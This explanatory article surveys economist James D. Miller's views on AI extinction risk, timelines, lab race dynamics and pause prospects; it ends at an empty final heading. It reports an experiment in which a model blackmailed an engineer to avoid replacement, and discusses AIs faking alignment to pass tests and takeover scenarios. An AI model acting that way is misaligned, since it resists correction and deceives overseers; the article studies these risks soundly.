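# James D. Miller on AI doom, pausing and timelines since ChatGPT

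## Who is James D. Miller, and what did he say about AI in 2012?

James D. Miller is an economics professor at Smith College. His popular book *Singularity Rising* (2012) is about what would happen to jobs, savings and human survival if machines or enhanced people became far smarter than anyone alive today. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he has argued in essays, forum posts and podcasts that competition between AI developers will probably produce a machine that kills everyone. He is not the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who also writes about AI risk.

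Miller's CV lists a law degree from Stanford in 1992, a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago in 1997, and a post at Smith College since 1996. His first books were a guide to game theory and a microeconomics textbook. An older version of the CV also lists his unsuccessful run for the Massachusetts State Senate as the Republican nominee in 2004. Smith's profile, *James Miller*, gives his specialities as law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology, and mentions his podcast, *Future Strategist*.

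Miller joined the small group of people worried about AI well before most academics had heard of it. He spoke at the 2008 Singularity Summit, and that November he wrote a guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", for a long online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could very suddenly improve itself to overwhelming power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the debate as a book and thanked Miller in it (MIRI 2013). By then he was a research adviser to the institute. He is also a long-standing user of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, and his account, James_Miller, has posts from as late as November 2024.

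### Some terms

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or beats people across the full range of mental skills.

The singularity is the point at which machine or enhanced human intelligence transforms civilisation beyond prediction. In a 2015 interview for Emerj's *A Wealthier, Healthier Society through Increased Automation*, Miller described it as a time when "an increase in human or machine intelligence radically changes civilization", and added that "maybe it brings utopia, maybe it destroys us".

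Alignment means giving an AI the goals its makers, or humanity, want it to have. In the early 2010s, people in Miller's circle more often spoke of "friendly AI".

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People differ over which outcomes they count, so their figures may not be comparable, but the estimates vary enormously. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written several papers with Miller, has said 99%, while Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, puts the risk at effectively zero.

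### *Singularity Rising*

Miller's case in the book begins with the brain. *James Miller on the Economics of the Singularity* (2012), the Technology Liberation Front blog's summary of a podcast from that November, outlines the argument. Miller holds that brains are in effect computers made of organic matter, so Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and faster computer chips, is carrying the world towards a singularity. Everything an economy produces ultimately comes from human brains, he argues, so better brains, or machines that outthink them, could raise output beyond anything people can now imagine.

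The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already used the same trend to predict that the event would happen in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil extrapolated the price of hardware, expecting a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s, and combined this with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to upend society. His date depends heavily on that guess. Forecasters can use Moore's law to predict when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but not how much is enough or whether programmers will know what to run on it.

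Miller described several routes to the singularity, the most dangerous of which was a self-improving AI. In the book he imagined an AI of roughly human ability that reads its own source code, builds a copy of itself with one improvement, and tests whether the copy is smarter. If it is, the copy takes over from the original. Because it is smarter, it finds improvements that the original missed, and the cycle repeats. Yudkowsky calls this runaway process "foom"; the more formal name is an intelligence explosion.

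How fast could this go? Miller wrote of "a period of weeks, days, or even hours", a phrase that Hanson, in *Miller's Singularity Rising*, quotes from an advance copy. Hanson found three arguments for so short a time:

- Tiny factories that copy themselves might double in number every hour, so physical power could follow quickly on intelligence.
- On a scale of all possible minds, a chimpanzee sits close to John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. A small change in design may therefore bring a very large change in ability.
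- Evolution has trouble coordinating several changes at once and can build only with certain materials and structures, whereas an AI redesigning itself would escape both limits.

Hanson did not see how any of this lets one machine overtake the rest of the world in weeks. Miller had raised that objection himself on pages 215 and 216. He wrote that a James Bond villain on a private island would never out-invent every weapons laboratory on Earth. An AI in the same position must beat all of mankind in a race to innovate, and must "finish before humanity completes its next stride". He conceded that an AI only slightly brighter than von Neumann would have no chance, but held that a sufficiently smart one certainly could. The two disagree about whether a machine could get from the first level to the second alone before people, or other machines, caught up.

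Brain emulation is another route, which Miller covered in chapter 13. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as software, and could then copy it as easily as any other file. Miller relied heavily in this chapter on Hanson, who has worked on the idea for years. Hanson pointed out that Miller pictured emulations only as a large economy of many minds, and other AI only as a single all-powerful machine, and never explained why he left out an economy of many AIs.

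In the remaining route, genetic selection and drugs might raise human intelligence directly, without thinking machines. The publisher's description of the book, reprinted at greater length in *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (Danaylov, 2013), gives the example of pills developed for Alzheimer's patients and tired soldiers that turn out to raise everyone's IQ and add a percentage point to world economic growth.

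The promised wealth was very large but unevenly spread. In one scenario in that description, people merge with machines and become fantastically rich and nearly immortal. In another, billions of cheap AIs compete with human workers and push wages to almost nothing, while investors prosper. But in the 2015 interview Miller called it a mistake to think that not working is bad for people, and Danaylov singled out his notion of "honorable unemployment" as one of the book's more hopeful ideas.

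In *Singularity Rising*, Miller argues that a superintelligence could cause human extinction without malice. An AI-generated abstract of the book describes a superintelligence that uses up the planet's resources because human welfare does not figure in its goals. Miller gives the example of someone asking an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep a cup on a table for a week, which he repeated in his 2023 essay *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, citing page 28 of the book. The ASI can always make success a little more certain, say by cutting the chance of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, and it might rearrange the atoms of the solar system to do so. According to a LessWrong reader commenting on a repost of "Billion Dollar Bots", the book also makes the point that a nuclear power might attack a rival it believed was close to a self-improving AI, whether or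 not the belief was true.

Hanson reports that Miller never says which routes he thinks likely or when any of them might arrive. Miller was nevertheless confident that one would come eventually, called Kurzweil's 2045 forecast "robust", and gave readers personal advice as though they would live to see it. The publisher's description has him speculating about the next forty years, which also points to the middle of the century. Neither Hanson's review nor the publisher's description gives a probability of extinction, and nothing from this period amounts to a P(doom). The closest is a remark from July 2013, when Miller said he saw "a significant chance" of an intelligence explosion that takes an AGI from human level to vastly beyond it in days, but that remark doesn't address whether people would survive.

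Hanson also observes that Miller usually writes in the book as a tutor, explaining the common positions and the intuitions behind them, much as he does in his economics textbook. A scenario's appearance in the book is therefore weak evidence that Miller expected it.

### Why a firm might knowingly build a dangerous AI

Miller himself argued, on pages 47 to 53 of the book and again in a chapter for an academic collection, that ordinary self-interest could lead people to build an AI they knew might kill everyone. The chapter, *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity*, is about a company trying to create AGI for profit. (The publisher dates it 2012; Miller cites it as 2013.) Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Miller about the chapter for MIRI, which Muehlhauser then ran, in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013).

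Miller described three possible outcomes for the company. In "Unsuccessful", it fails and its investors lose their money. In "Riches", it succeeds and they become enormously wealthy. In "Foom", it creates an AGI that soon makes money worthless, either by ending scarcity or by wiping out humanity.

He explained the consequence by analogy with an asteroid that might destroy the Earth. You should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because if you lose the bet you will be dead anyway. Shares in the AGI company work the same way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the company has a one in ten chance of Riches, which would multiply an investor's stake by five, and a nine in ten chance of failing harmlessly. Each dollar invested returns fifty cents on average, so nobody should buy. If the managers then adopt what Miller called an "evil alternative" research plan, the chance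 of Riches is still one in ten, but every failure ends in a foom that destroys humanity. In every future where money is still worth having, investors get back five times their stake. The shares are therefore much more attractive, even though the new plan is far worse for the world and no more likely to succeed.

By the same logic, investors are indifferent to the kind of foom they get. Shareholders would earn no more from a utopia without money than from extinction, so they have no financial reason to fund safety work that would bring about the utopia instead. Miller concluded that such a company might even deliberately make its software incompatible with a friendly AI design.

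Muehlhauser objected that nobody can stop an asteroid by declining to bet, but investors can decline to fund the company. Miller answered with a story borrowed from Tolkien. A mine probably contains mithril, a very valuable metal, but digging may wake a Balrog, a demon that would destroy civilisation. The mine's promoter tells each investor that if they don't provide the money, someone else will, perhaps one of the many people who don't believe in Balrogs. The promoter adds that if this mine closes, another party will dig, and that some nation will eventually seek mithril for its military uses. Each investor therefore bears the risk either way and may as well share the profit.

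When weighing the risk that a company will destroy mankind, a selfish investor considers only how much their own investment would change that probability. For almost anyone, the change is close to zero. In his review of the book, Hanson counted this among Miller's personal contributions: preventing the end of the world is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and private firms will supply too little of it.

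Hanson was more critical of the chapter itself. In a reply printed with it, he accepted its logic but called its assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller had imagined one public company building the whole system at once and remaking the world overnight. Hanson expected an industry in which many firms each improve a small part. He added that a private company would be more likely than a public one to attempt such an ambitious project, and that most private companies have a controlling shareholder, who would probably consider futures in which money is worthless.

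In the MIRI interview, Miller said that his analysis "does become worthless" for anyone who sufficiently discounts a foom, and that the history of technology favours Hanson's side. He kept his view largely because of Yudkowsky's arguments. He may have conceded too much, because only his asteroid argument needs a sudden foom. It depends on money losing its value before shareholders can react. The mithril argument needs only a dangerous prize and enough rivals that no single one of them makes a difference, and the crowded industry Hanson predicted fits that description better than Miller's lone company did. Miller has carried this second argument into his writing since ChatGPT.

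He had also begun to apply it to governments. In the 2015 interview he said that slowing technology is much harder internationally, because if the United States chose not to develop faster chips, another country such as China would. He thought the best policy for the time being was to put more money into AI safety.

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed training chess programs as advisers, or "oracles". Some would give advice meant to help the player win, and others would give plausible advice meant to make the player lose, so that people could practise handling a cleverer machine they cannot trust. They judged the wider idea, confining a powerful AI to sending and receiving messages, "only moderately promising" and likely to work for a short time at best. The plan assumed that developers would keep a powerful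 AI shut away while they checked it, and Miller wrote in 2023 that such extreme caution had still seemed plausible to him in 2020.

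## How likely does he think catastrophe is, and how soon?

Miller's earliest figure dates from 23 May 2023. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, which he wrote for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he "cautiously" put humanity's chance of survival at between ten and forty percent, which implies a P(doom) of 60 to 90%. He set no deadline. His best hope was that an ASI with the wrong goals would find some practical reason to keep people around and leave them a small share of the universe. People might then live far better than they do now. Miller counts this as survival, though some philosophers would call it an existential catastrophe.

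Miller calculated only one part of his estimate, the chance that aliens save humanity. He thought it worth considering that some of the UFOs reported by the US Navy are extraterrestrial. As a pessimistic guess, he gave a 10% chance that aliens are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop an ASI from exterminating humanity, and a 50% chance that they would do so without exterminating humanity themselves. These multiply to 2.5%, so by his reckoning P(doom) is at most 97.5%. He gave no odds for the other steps in his argument, and the range as a whole is a judgement.

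Miller appeared on the writer Razib Khan's podcast, *Unsupervised Learning*, in an episode released on 23 February 2024. According to Khan's (2024) notes, Miller gave a 10% probability that Kurzweil is right and people will become immortal, and a 90% probability that AI, in Khan's words, "will simply shove us aside" as it consumes the planet's resources.

The two forecasts define a good outcome differently, so he could hold both without having changed his mind, even though the podcast forecast looks like a move to the pessimistic end of his 2023 range. In 2023 the good outcome was survival of almost any kind, while in the podcast it was Kurzweil's near-divine immortality. The notes don't include a future in which people merely carry on.

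In his 2025 essay for the magazine *Aporia*, *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, Miller accepted the label "AI doomer" as derisive but accurate. He wrote that if people build an AI much smarter than themselves before learning to align it, the result would probably be extinction or "perhaps something worse". He later described AI as the technology "I believe will probably end up killing me", without any condition, which suggests that he doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment in time. He gave no number, but "probably" means more than half, which fits either of the earlier estimates.

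*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026), an essay from January 2026, describes thirteen ways an ASI could go wrong and calls each a reason for "a significant risk of catastrophe", but doesn't say how large the risk is. Miller wrote it with a great deal of help from AI, which he says he has relied on since a stroke. His LessWrong comments, which run to June 2026, give no new figure either. In them he mentions that he teaches a course at Smith on the economics of future technology that covers the reasons to be pessimistic about AI, and that his students ask why he doesn't devote himself to having fun.

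### The argument for doom

Miller starts from the way developers make AI. They train a modern system on huge amounts of data instead of writing goals into it, and whatever preferences it has emerge from patterns that people cannot read. In the *Aporia* essay he cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the urgency of interpretability, the ability to tell from an AI's inner workings what it is doing and why. Without it, developers can't predict what a more powerful system will value, and they may not notice a dangerous goal until too late. They also can't count on greater intelligence to give a system better goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Miller discusses in the 2023 essay, a mind of any intelligence can have any goal, even one as worthless as making paperclips.

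So far this is an argument for uncertainty, since an AI whose mind nobody can read might still turn out to be kind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given a reason to think it could. As Miller reports him, Aaronson asks which values are likely, rather than merely possible, in an AI trained on material that humans produced. Miller turns this into a test by asking whether an AI trained on the internet, which is full of people who love cute cats, would sacrifice countless cats for a negligible gain towards its goal. If it would hold back although no programmer told it to, then training on human material has given it at least one human value.

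Miller doesn't reject this, but he denies that a more human mind is clearly safer. A paperclip maximizer has no interest in torture, but a more humanlike mind might. He asks the reader to compare two minds. The first, drawn at random from all possible ASIs, has a 99% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of supporting human prosperity. The second, produced by machine learning, has a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of making people suffer. He says it is uncertain which is preferable.

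Which mind is better depends on how bad the suffering is. Let a good outcome be worth 1, extinction 0, and the suffering outcome −S. The first mind is then worth 0.01 on average and the second 0.90 − 0.01S, so the second is better unless the suffering is at least 89 times as bad as a good future is good. If bare survival is worth only half as much as prosperity, the threshold falls to 44. Some people do hold views like that about extreme and lasting agony, and Miller has written that he fears death less than a stroke that would leave him conscious, in pain and unable to move. But the example doesn't support a high estimate of extinction, because if ASIs resemble the second mind, the chance that they kill everyone is 9%, far below anything Miller has proposed.

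His pessimism depends more on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. An AI whose goal is to write poetry and one whose goal is to explore galaxies will both do better with more resources and more ability, and neither will achieve anything if someone switches it off. Miller considers the pursuit of resources the most dangerous of these, because people are made of usable atoms and depend on things an ASI might use for other purposes. An ASI asked to solve a simple mathematical problem could use up the observable universe building computers to check that mathematics is consistent. It could also kill people without seeking their atoms, if clean air or a stable climate interfered with its machinery, or if several ASIs fought one another and left the Earth uninhabitable.

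(The 2023 essay also has a cheerful paragraph suggesting that ASIs might converge on cooperation with people. A footnote discloses that ChatGPT wrote it.)

Aaronson and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, both dispute this step. Aaronson thinks powerful AI may remain a set of tools, no more able to plot against anyone than Windows 11 is. Miller replies, following the pseudonymous writer Gwern, that an AI that makes its own decisions will outperform one that waits for instructions, so competition would displace tools even if someone built safe ones. Later developments have supported that reply. In *No Humans Need Apply*, an essay from about March 2026, Miller could point to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that clears inboxes, sends emails and manages calendars for its users. But LeCun disputes that AI would want power, and software can do all of those tasks without wanting it.

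In an April 2023 Twitter exchange, LeCun told Miller that few of the smartest scientists and engineers want to be leaders, and that AI assistants won't want to take over "unless we build that drive into them". Miller agreed that this would count against instrumental convergence if true, but he thought an ASI with almost any goal would see that taking over would help achieve it, even if it had no separate desire to lead. He suggested an experiment in which an AI serves as a person's therapist and also plays games against them, with the AI's score rising sharply if the human stops making moves. The experiment would test whether the AI starts saying things meant to hurt the player, or even to drive the player to suicide.

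By 2025 he had some evidence of a similar kind. In the *Aporia* essay, he writes that Anthropic had one of its models play an office assistant in a fictional company. The model could read staff messages showing that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer to prevent the replacement. Miller adds that an OpenAI model did something similar.

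The result is awkward for LeCun, because an office assistant's job doesn't include self-preservation. But Anthropic invented the company and supplied the threat and the secret. The experiment shows that a model may harm someone to stay in service when it has a motive and an obvious means. It can't show how often that would happen in ordinary use, and it has little bearing on the drive to acquire resources, which worries Miller more.

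Miller uses the "King Lear problem", an analogy for which he cites an essay by Holden Karnofsky, to explain why developers can't simply test an AI for loyalty before trusting it. Lear divides his kingdom among his daughters according to how well they profess to love him. He banishes Cordelia, who answers honestly. Goneril and Regan understand exactly what he wants to hear and say it, but they don't share his wishes, and their behaviour changes only once they have power over him. An AI could likewise understand human values in detail without adopting any of them. The better it gets at recognising what its examiners are looking for, the less they can learn from a good result. They also can't run the decisive test, because that would mean giving the AI a real opportunity to destroy them.

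Honesty might even put an AI at a disadvantage. Miller imagines two AIs competing for people's trust. One cares equally about human welfare and paperclips and never deceives anyone. The other cares nothing for living things and says whatever will win trust. Each warns people about its rival, and the liar can make the stronger case because the honest AI has already admitted to caring about paperclips.

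In *Precedents for the Unprecedented* he supports this with cases in which inspection rewarded deceit. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and switched the car to a cleaner mode during the test. Cuckoos evolved eggs that resemble their hosts' eggs because the hosts throw out any that look wrong. These examples make the mechanism believable, but Miller picked cases of failure, and the Volkswagen cheat is famous because it was discovered. When a reader pointed out that the essay left out successful defences, Miller agreed that including them would have made it stronger.

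Miller uses a story about smiles, which he says is probably not original to him, to explain why an AI could understand what people want and still not want it too. Developers train an AI to make people happy. Happiness is hard to measure, but happy people usually smile, so the AI gets its rewards when people smile and comes to treat smiling as the goal. Later it becomes smart enough to tell smiling from happiness, but by then it wants smiles. Letting its developers correct it would mean fewer smiles, so it pretends to share their goal until it is strong enough to act on its own. Then it wires everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile, however much they suffer.

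This is called mesa-optimisation, where a training process aimed at one goal produces a system that pursues another. Miller's main evidence that it can happen is human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes by giving them sexual desire, which worked well enough before contraception. People now know what evolution selected them for and mostly don't care. Miller thinks most would refuse a treatment that made them want as many descendants as possible. The parallel supports the idea that a trained mind can end up with the wrong goal and defend it. It is weaker evidence of how far wrong the goal will be, because no one was checking and correcting the results of evolution along the way, as AI developers can at least try to do with their systems.

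The last step is whether an ASI would have the power to defeat humanity, since one with terrible goals is harmless if it can't. Miller knew that the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks extinction by ASI highly unlikely, had objected to treating intelligence as a magic potion. (Pinker has kept up the argument, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.) Miller replied with a thought experiment in which a million connected copies of a program as clever as John von Neumann, each running a million times faster than his brain, have a week to improve their own code. He called the result ASI-Johnny. Even before any improvement, each copy would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week, and together they would do about 19 billion. In 2012 Miller had conceded that an AI only slightly brighter than von Neumann would have no chance against the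 world, but ASI-Johnny doesn't need to be much brighter, given its numbers and speed.

Miller thought ASI-Johnny could probably overpower humanity as easily as people with tools overpower chimpanzees, and that it would soon develop the nanotechnology to survive without humans. He also raised the best objection, which is that thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, and new technology may depend on experiments that take months or years. He doubted that this would delay ASI-Johnny for long, because it could design robots to do the work and people would probably hurry to supply them. His proposed test was whether AI starts to produce commercial and military breakthroughs outside software. In the March 2026 essay he noted that AI was already helping to settle open problems in mathematics. That goes beyond routine programming, but mathematics needs no laboratory, so this progress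 doesn't ease the bottleneck of slow experiments.

His January 2026 essay offers a way round it. Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires with tiny forces and without inventing anything on the spot. Cortés recruited peoples who already hated the Aztecs. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in the middle of a civil war and used the empire's own chain of command. An ASI that could persuade and organise people much better than any politician might take over in the same way and do its slow experiments afterwards. Disease also helped Pizarro, as Miller mentions, so superior strategy doesn't fully explain his success.

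### How soon?

Miller's clearest dates come from the Khan episode. According to Khan's notes, he is "very bullish" on Kurzweil's prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, and he expects nearly godlike AI around 2050. In between, he expects ten or twenty "incredible" years of growth, during which people will change careers about every five years as their jobs disappear. After that, humans would be obsolete, and the next generation might be the last.

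The twenty-year gap is odd because in 2013 Miller saw a significant chance that an AI would go from human level to far beyond it in days. Khan doesn't say whether Miller had changed his mind. The notes may leave out much of the uncertainty, as podcast summaries tend to.

Khan also asked how *Singularity Rising* had held up. Miller was satisfied with the first third of the book, on computing. He said large language models had seemed to arrive in a sudden jump, but the smoothed trend still pointed to human-level AI by 2030. He was disappointed that biology had made far less progress in enhancing people than he had expected, and the two discussed whether science or politics was to blame. Miller ended by arguing for a programme to clone von Neumann and Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister.

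About a year later, his timeline sounded shorter. In the *Aporia* essay he asked whether it was realistic to assume that humans would still be employable "five or ten years from now", which from 2025 means 2030 to 2035. The question is rhetorical and gives no date for an ASI. Still, if most people are unemployable by 2035, they can hardly keep changing careers every five years until 2050.

### Acting on the forecast

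Miller thinks such forecasts matter before they come true, because people act on them, and he gives a medical decision of his own as an example. His stroke, at 57, came from a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain. He could leave it alone and accept a risk of another stroke of a few percent a year, or have radiation treatment that offered no immediate benefit and might never work. His doctors disagreed. His expectations about AI inclined him towards leaving it alone. If AI kills everyone, a risky treatment would do him little good, and if AI transforms medicine, a much safer one could arrive within a few years. The radiation would be worth having only if progress were slow and ordinary, which he evidently doesn't expect.

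He applies the same reasoning to schooling. He writes that in about 2015 parents could reasonably push a 14-year-old through pointless homework and clubs chosen to impress colleges, but he sees no reason to "continue the charade" if nobody will need the graduate's labour.

In *No Humans Need Apply* he extends the point to employers. Managers who expect software to do more of the work next year have reason to freeze hiring and cut training now, well before the software can replace anyone. Beginners suffer first, since a firm trains them for work it may never need them to do. He adds that healthy employment figures are weak evidence that jobs are safe, because firms take time to reorganise around a new technology. That is plausible, but it makes his forecast hard to check, because employment could stay steady for some years whether he is right or wrong.

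Miller argues that the prospect of AI arriving soon could also change politics. The usual warning to Republicans who might abuse power is that the Democrats will eventually be back in office, and that warning loses its force if AI may arrive before another political cycle.

One of his examples is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. He thinks confidence in AI could be more dangerous there than fear of it. If leaders believe that AI is controllable and will give absolute dominance to whoever has it, then a war over Taiwan "suddenly becomes rational". The scenario is hypothetical, and Miller cites no government that has reasoned this way. A leader who shared his P(doom) would have much less to fight for, since even the winner would probably not control the ASI.

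## Does he think AI can be paused, and what does he say of the labs?

Miller would welcome a slowdown, but in 2023 he thought one was unlikely. He blamed the labs' situation more than their motives. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us* he accepted that many people in the labs probably believe their systems will be safe, but he worried that self-interest could keep them working even if they stopped believing it.

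### The race between labs

Miller asks the reader to suppose that ASI is either inherently safe or inherently unsafe, and that several organisations are trying to build it. Each lab can reason that if ASI is unsafe, a rival will build it anyway and everyone will die, and that if ASI is safe, holding back only means losing the rewards. So it may as well continue, since at worst it would bring extinction forward by a few months. Miller made much the same argument about investors in 2013, with his story of the mine and the Balrog.

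To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab thinks there is an 80% chance that ASI is unsafe. It values the prize at 100 if ASI is safe, and counts dying some months sooner as a loss of 5. The expected gain from racing is 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the expected loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the lab races even though it believes the technology will probably kill everyone. Now suppose that the lab's own restraint would prevent the catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from racing is then 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, and the lab should stop.

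A real lab would be somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that its restraint would prevent the catastrophe if ASI is unsafe. The expected loss from racing is then 0.8 × (1,000q + 5(1 − q)), which is more than 20 once q passes about 2%. So Miller's argument works only if a lab thinks it is almost powerless, or if it doesn't value human survival much more highly than the prize. A small company well behind the leaders could reasonably think itself powerless, but that is harder to believe of a leading company, whose rivals might slow down if it did.

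Miller also assumes in this scenario that the chance of ASI being unsafe doesn't depend on how fast labs build it. If a hurried ASI is more likely to be unsafe than a careful one, each lab that speeds up makes extinction more likely as well as earlier. Elsewhere in the essay, Miller says that haste could leave interpretability research behind, so he evidently thinks the race is worse than the scenario implies.

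### *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*

In January 2024 Miller set out the economics more fully in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* (2024), an essay for LessWrong. He wrote it as someone who "loved markets" and had published a free-market textbook, and he addressed it to people who share that outlook. If they believe that smarter-than-human AI is a serious threat to human survival, he argued, they should worry that markets are hurrying it along. (He used GPT-4 to find and improve weak sentences, as he explained when a reader asked.)

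The eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith observed that bakers feed people because it pays them to. Self-interest serves others less well when an activity has an externality, a harm or benefit to people not involved in it. Miller's first example is a noisy bakery with only a few neighbours, who can bargain with the baker, accept free bread as compensation, or move away.

He then makes the problem harder in stages. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but a government can measure the pollution and regulate it. Most cities in rich countries have clean air. If the pollution spreads around the world, governments have to agree with one another, which they do badly, as climate change shows.

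The problem gets worse if the benefits arrive now and the harm comes later. Miller points out that a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years has reason to fix it even if he is selling the house this year, because buyers will pay more for a sound roof. Politicians get no such reward for sparing their successors a crisis. Miller thinks the existential risk from AI is like pollution with delayed harm, where people also disagree about whether it is harmful at all, nobody knows when its effects will appear, and politicians don't understand how it works. He sees trillions of dollars in profit as the reason to carry on.

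The comparison explains why he doesn't expect customers or voters to fix the problem on their own. It doesn't show that the harm is real, and he doesn't claim it does, so someone who thinks AI is safe can accept every step of the argument and still see no market failure.

Miller also considers an employee who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but does capability research, which makes AI more powerful rather than safer. He argues that this person can morally justify staying because the lab would hire someone else if they quit. Quitting therefore matters only to the extent that they are better at the job than their replacement. To use another invented figure, if the replacement is 95% as productive, quitting removes 5% of one researcher's output.

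This probably understates the effect. If the lab hires a replacement from a rival, the rival is then short of a researcher. The gap closes only when someone new enters the field, and that person may be much less able than the one who left. The calculation also leaves out anything a departing employee might achieve by speaking publicly or persuading colleagues to leave too.

Miller concludes that competition could keep everyone building AI even if they all knew they were pushing humanity towards extinction and would all give up a good deal of wealth to reduce the risk. He calls this "a true market failure".

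### Letting the labs collude

His suggested remedy also comes from Smith, who complained that people in the same trade seldom meet without plotting "against the public" to raise prices. Governments normally try to prevent such collusion, but Miller proposes allowing it among the existing AI firms so that they can agree to slow down. They would probably make higher profits and innovate less. Slower innovation is usually a drawback of cartels, but it is Miller's aim here.

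He admits that the firms could become too powerful or even use their position to take over the world. He says only that collusion may be a lesser evil than an unrestricted race.

One of several readers who objected in the comments accepted Miller's point about ordinary workers but asked whether it applied to a chief executive, who decides how the company spends its money. An executive who valued survival and thought ASI was near and dangerous could surely do better than keep funding capability research. Miller doesn't seem to have replied. He could have said that investors and staff would desert an executive who slowed down alone. That would limit the executive's power without making it negligible, and in the invented example above, a 2% chance of making the difference was enough.

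Another reader applied the Coase theorem to the problem. The theorem holds that people can bargain to an efficient outcome if property rights are secure and bargaining is easy. The reader thought property rights were the weak point, since an AI that overthrew governments could take everything. Miller answered that he had meant the noisy bakery to illustrate the theorem, and agreed that property rights aren't strong enough to deal with AI risk. He added that AI might make new solutions possible, including some that help with alignment.

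A third reader objected that the colluders would cheat. Each firm would gain a great deal by secretly continuing while its rivals waited. This is a serious problem for Miller's proposal, because allowing firms to make an agreement doesn't give them a reason to keep it. A law that allowed the agreement could also provide for inspections and penalties, but Miller mentions neither. He also doesn't explain how a deal among today's firms would restrain new or foreign ones.

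The same reader doubted that governments would do better, since they had failed to prevent nuclear arsenals large enough to destroy most of the developed world's cities. But the reader noted that governments don't let private companies buy plutonium freely, and suggested controlling the most advanced AI hardware similarly. Miller agreed with this comparison and said it "gives hope for governments slowing down AI development, if they have the will".

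Two replies gave reasons to doubt that hope. One was that chip controls would move the work into government laboratories with unlimited money, which might speed it up. The other was that graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, have too many other uses to be controlled that tightly, and that Chinese companies were already getting round American export rules through shell companies abroad.

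### Why he doubted there would be a pause

A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to building more powerful AI. In his May 2023 essay, Miller gave several reasons to expect neither a pause nor a slowdown. AI was becoming more profitable and more useful to armed forces. Governments could regulate it, but he thought they might be more inclined to subsidise it for military reasons. Ideally, in his view, they would at least agree not to subsidise it.

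He also suspected that ageing political leaders might push ahead with ASI despite a substantial risk of extinction, because it could extend their lives. In 2025 Miller described a similar conflict of his own, writing that his stroke had left him "opposing AI progress while needing it for my own recovery".

Waiting could also make a pause harder. Miller compares AI to farming, which some people have called humanity's worst mistake because early farmers lived more monotonous lives than hunter-gatherers. But once farming had increased the population, people couldn't feed everyone without it, and a society that gave it up would have lost wars to its larger neighbours. He imagines people coming to depend on AI in the same way, for defence, longer lives and emotional support, while their own skills decline. If they then learn that they can no longer trust it, they may accept a significant risk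 of extermination rather than switch it off.

This is his answer to Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg had argued that if AI doesn't improve too suddenly, many powerful parties with an interest in survival could act together against a dangerous one. Miller replies that they might see the danger and still be unwilling to accept the losses that acting would bring. The example shows how that could happen, but Miller also raises, as a question for further research, the possibility that a society might stop making its AI stronger while keeping the systems it already relies on.

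Two months before his essay, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't act quickly. None of the major companies complied, CBS News reports, and Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was meanwhile founding his own AI company.

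It is unclear whether Miller signed the letter. His name is not among the roughly 1,340 entries in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial early copy that includes Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, his co-authors on the chess paper. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, so he could have added his later. It is also unclear whether he signed the much larger Statement on Superintelligence (2025), which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

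Miller did think some things might change leaders' minds. An AI might do something that looked extremely dangerous, such as seizing computer clusters without permission, or advanced AI systems might warn people to stop. An AI planning to take over probably wouldn't give such a warning, but one that was too weak to deceive people might, or one that expected a different AI to take control.

He wrote that if the threat became convincing enough, the world might adopt an AI version of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though he said restricting powerful AI would have a much higher immediate cost. He was uncertain whether anyone could overcome the lack of trust between rivals, and he wanted research into how receptive China's political and technology leaders would be to a global slowdown.

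### Could AI solve alignment first?

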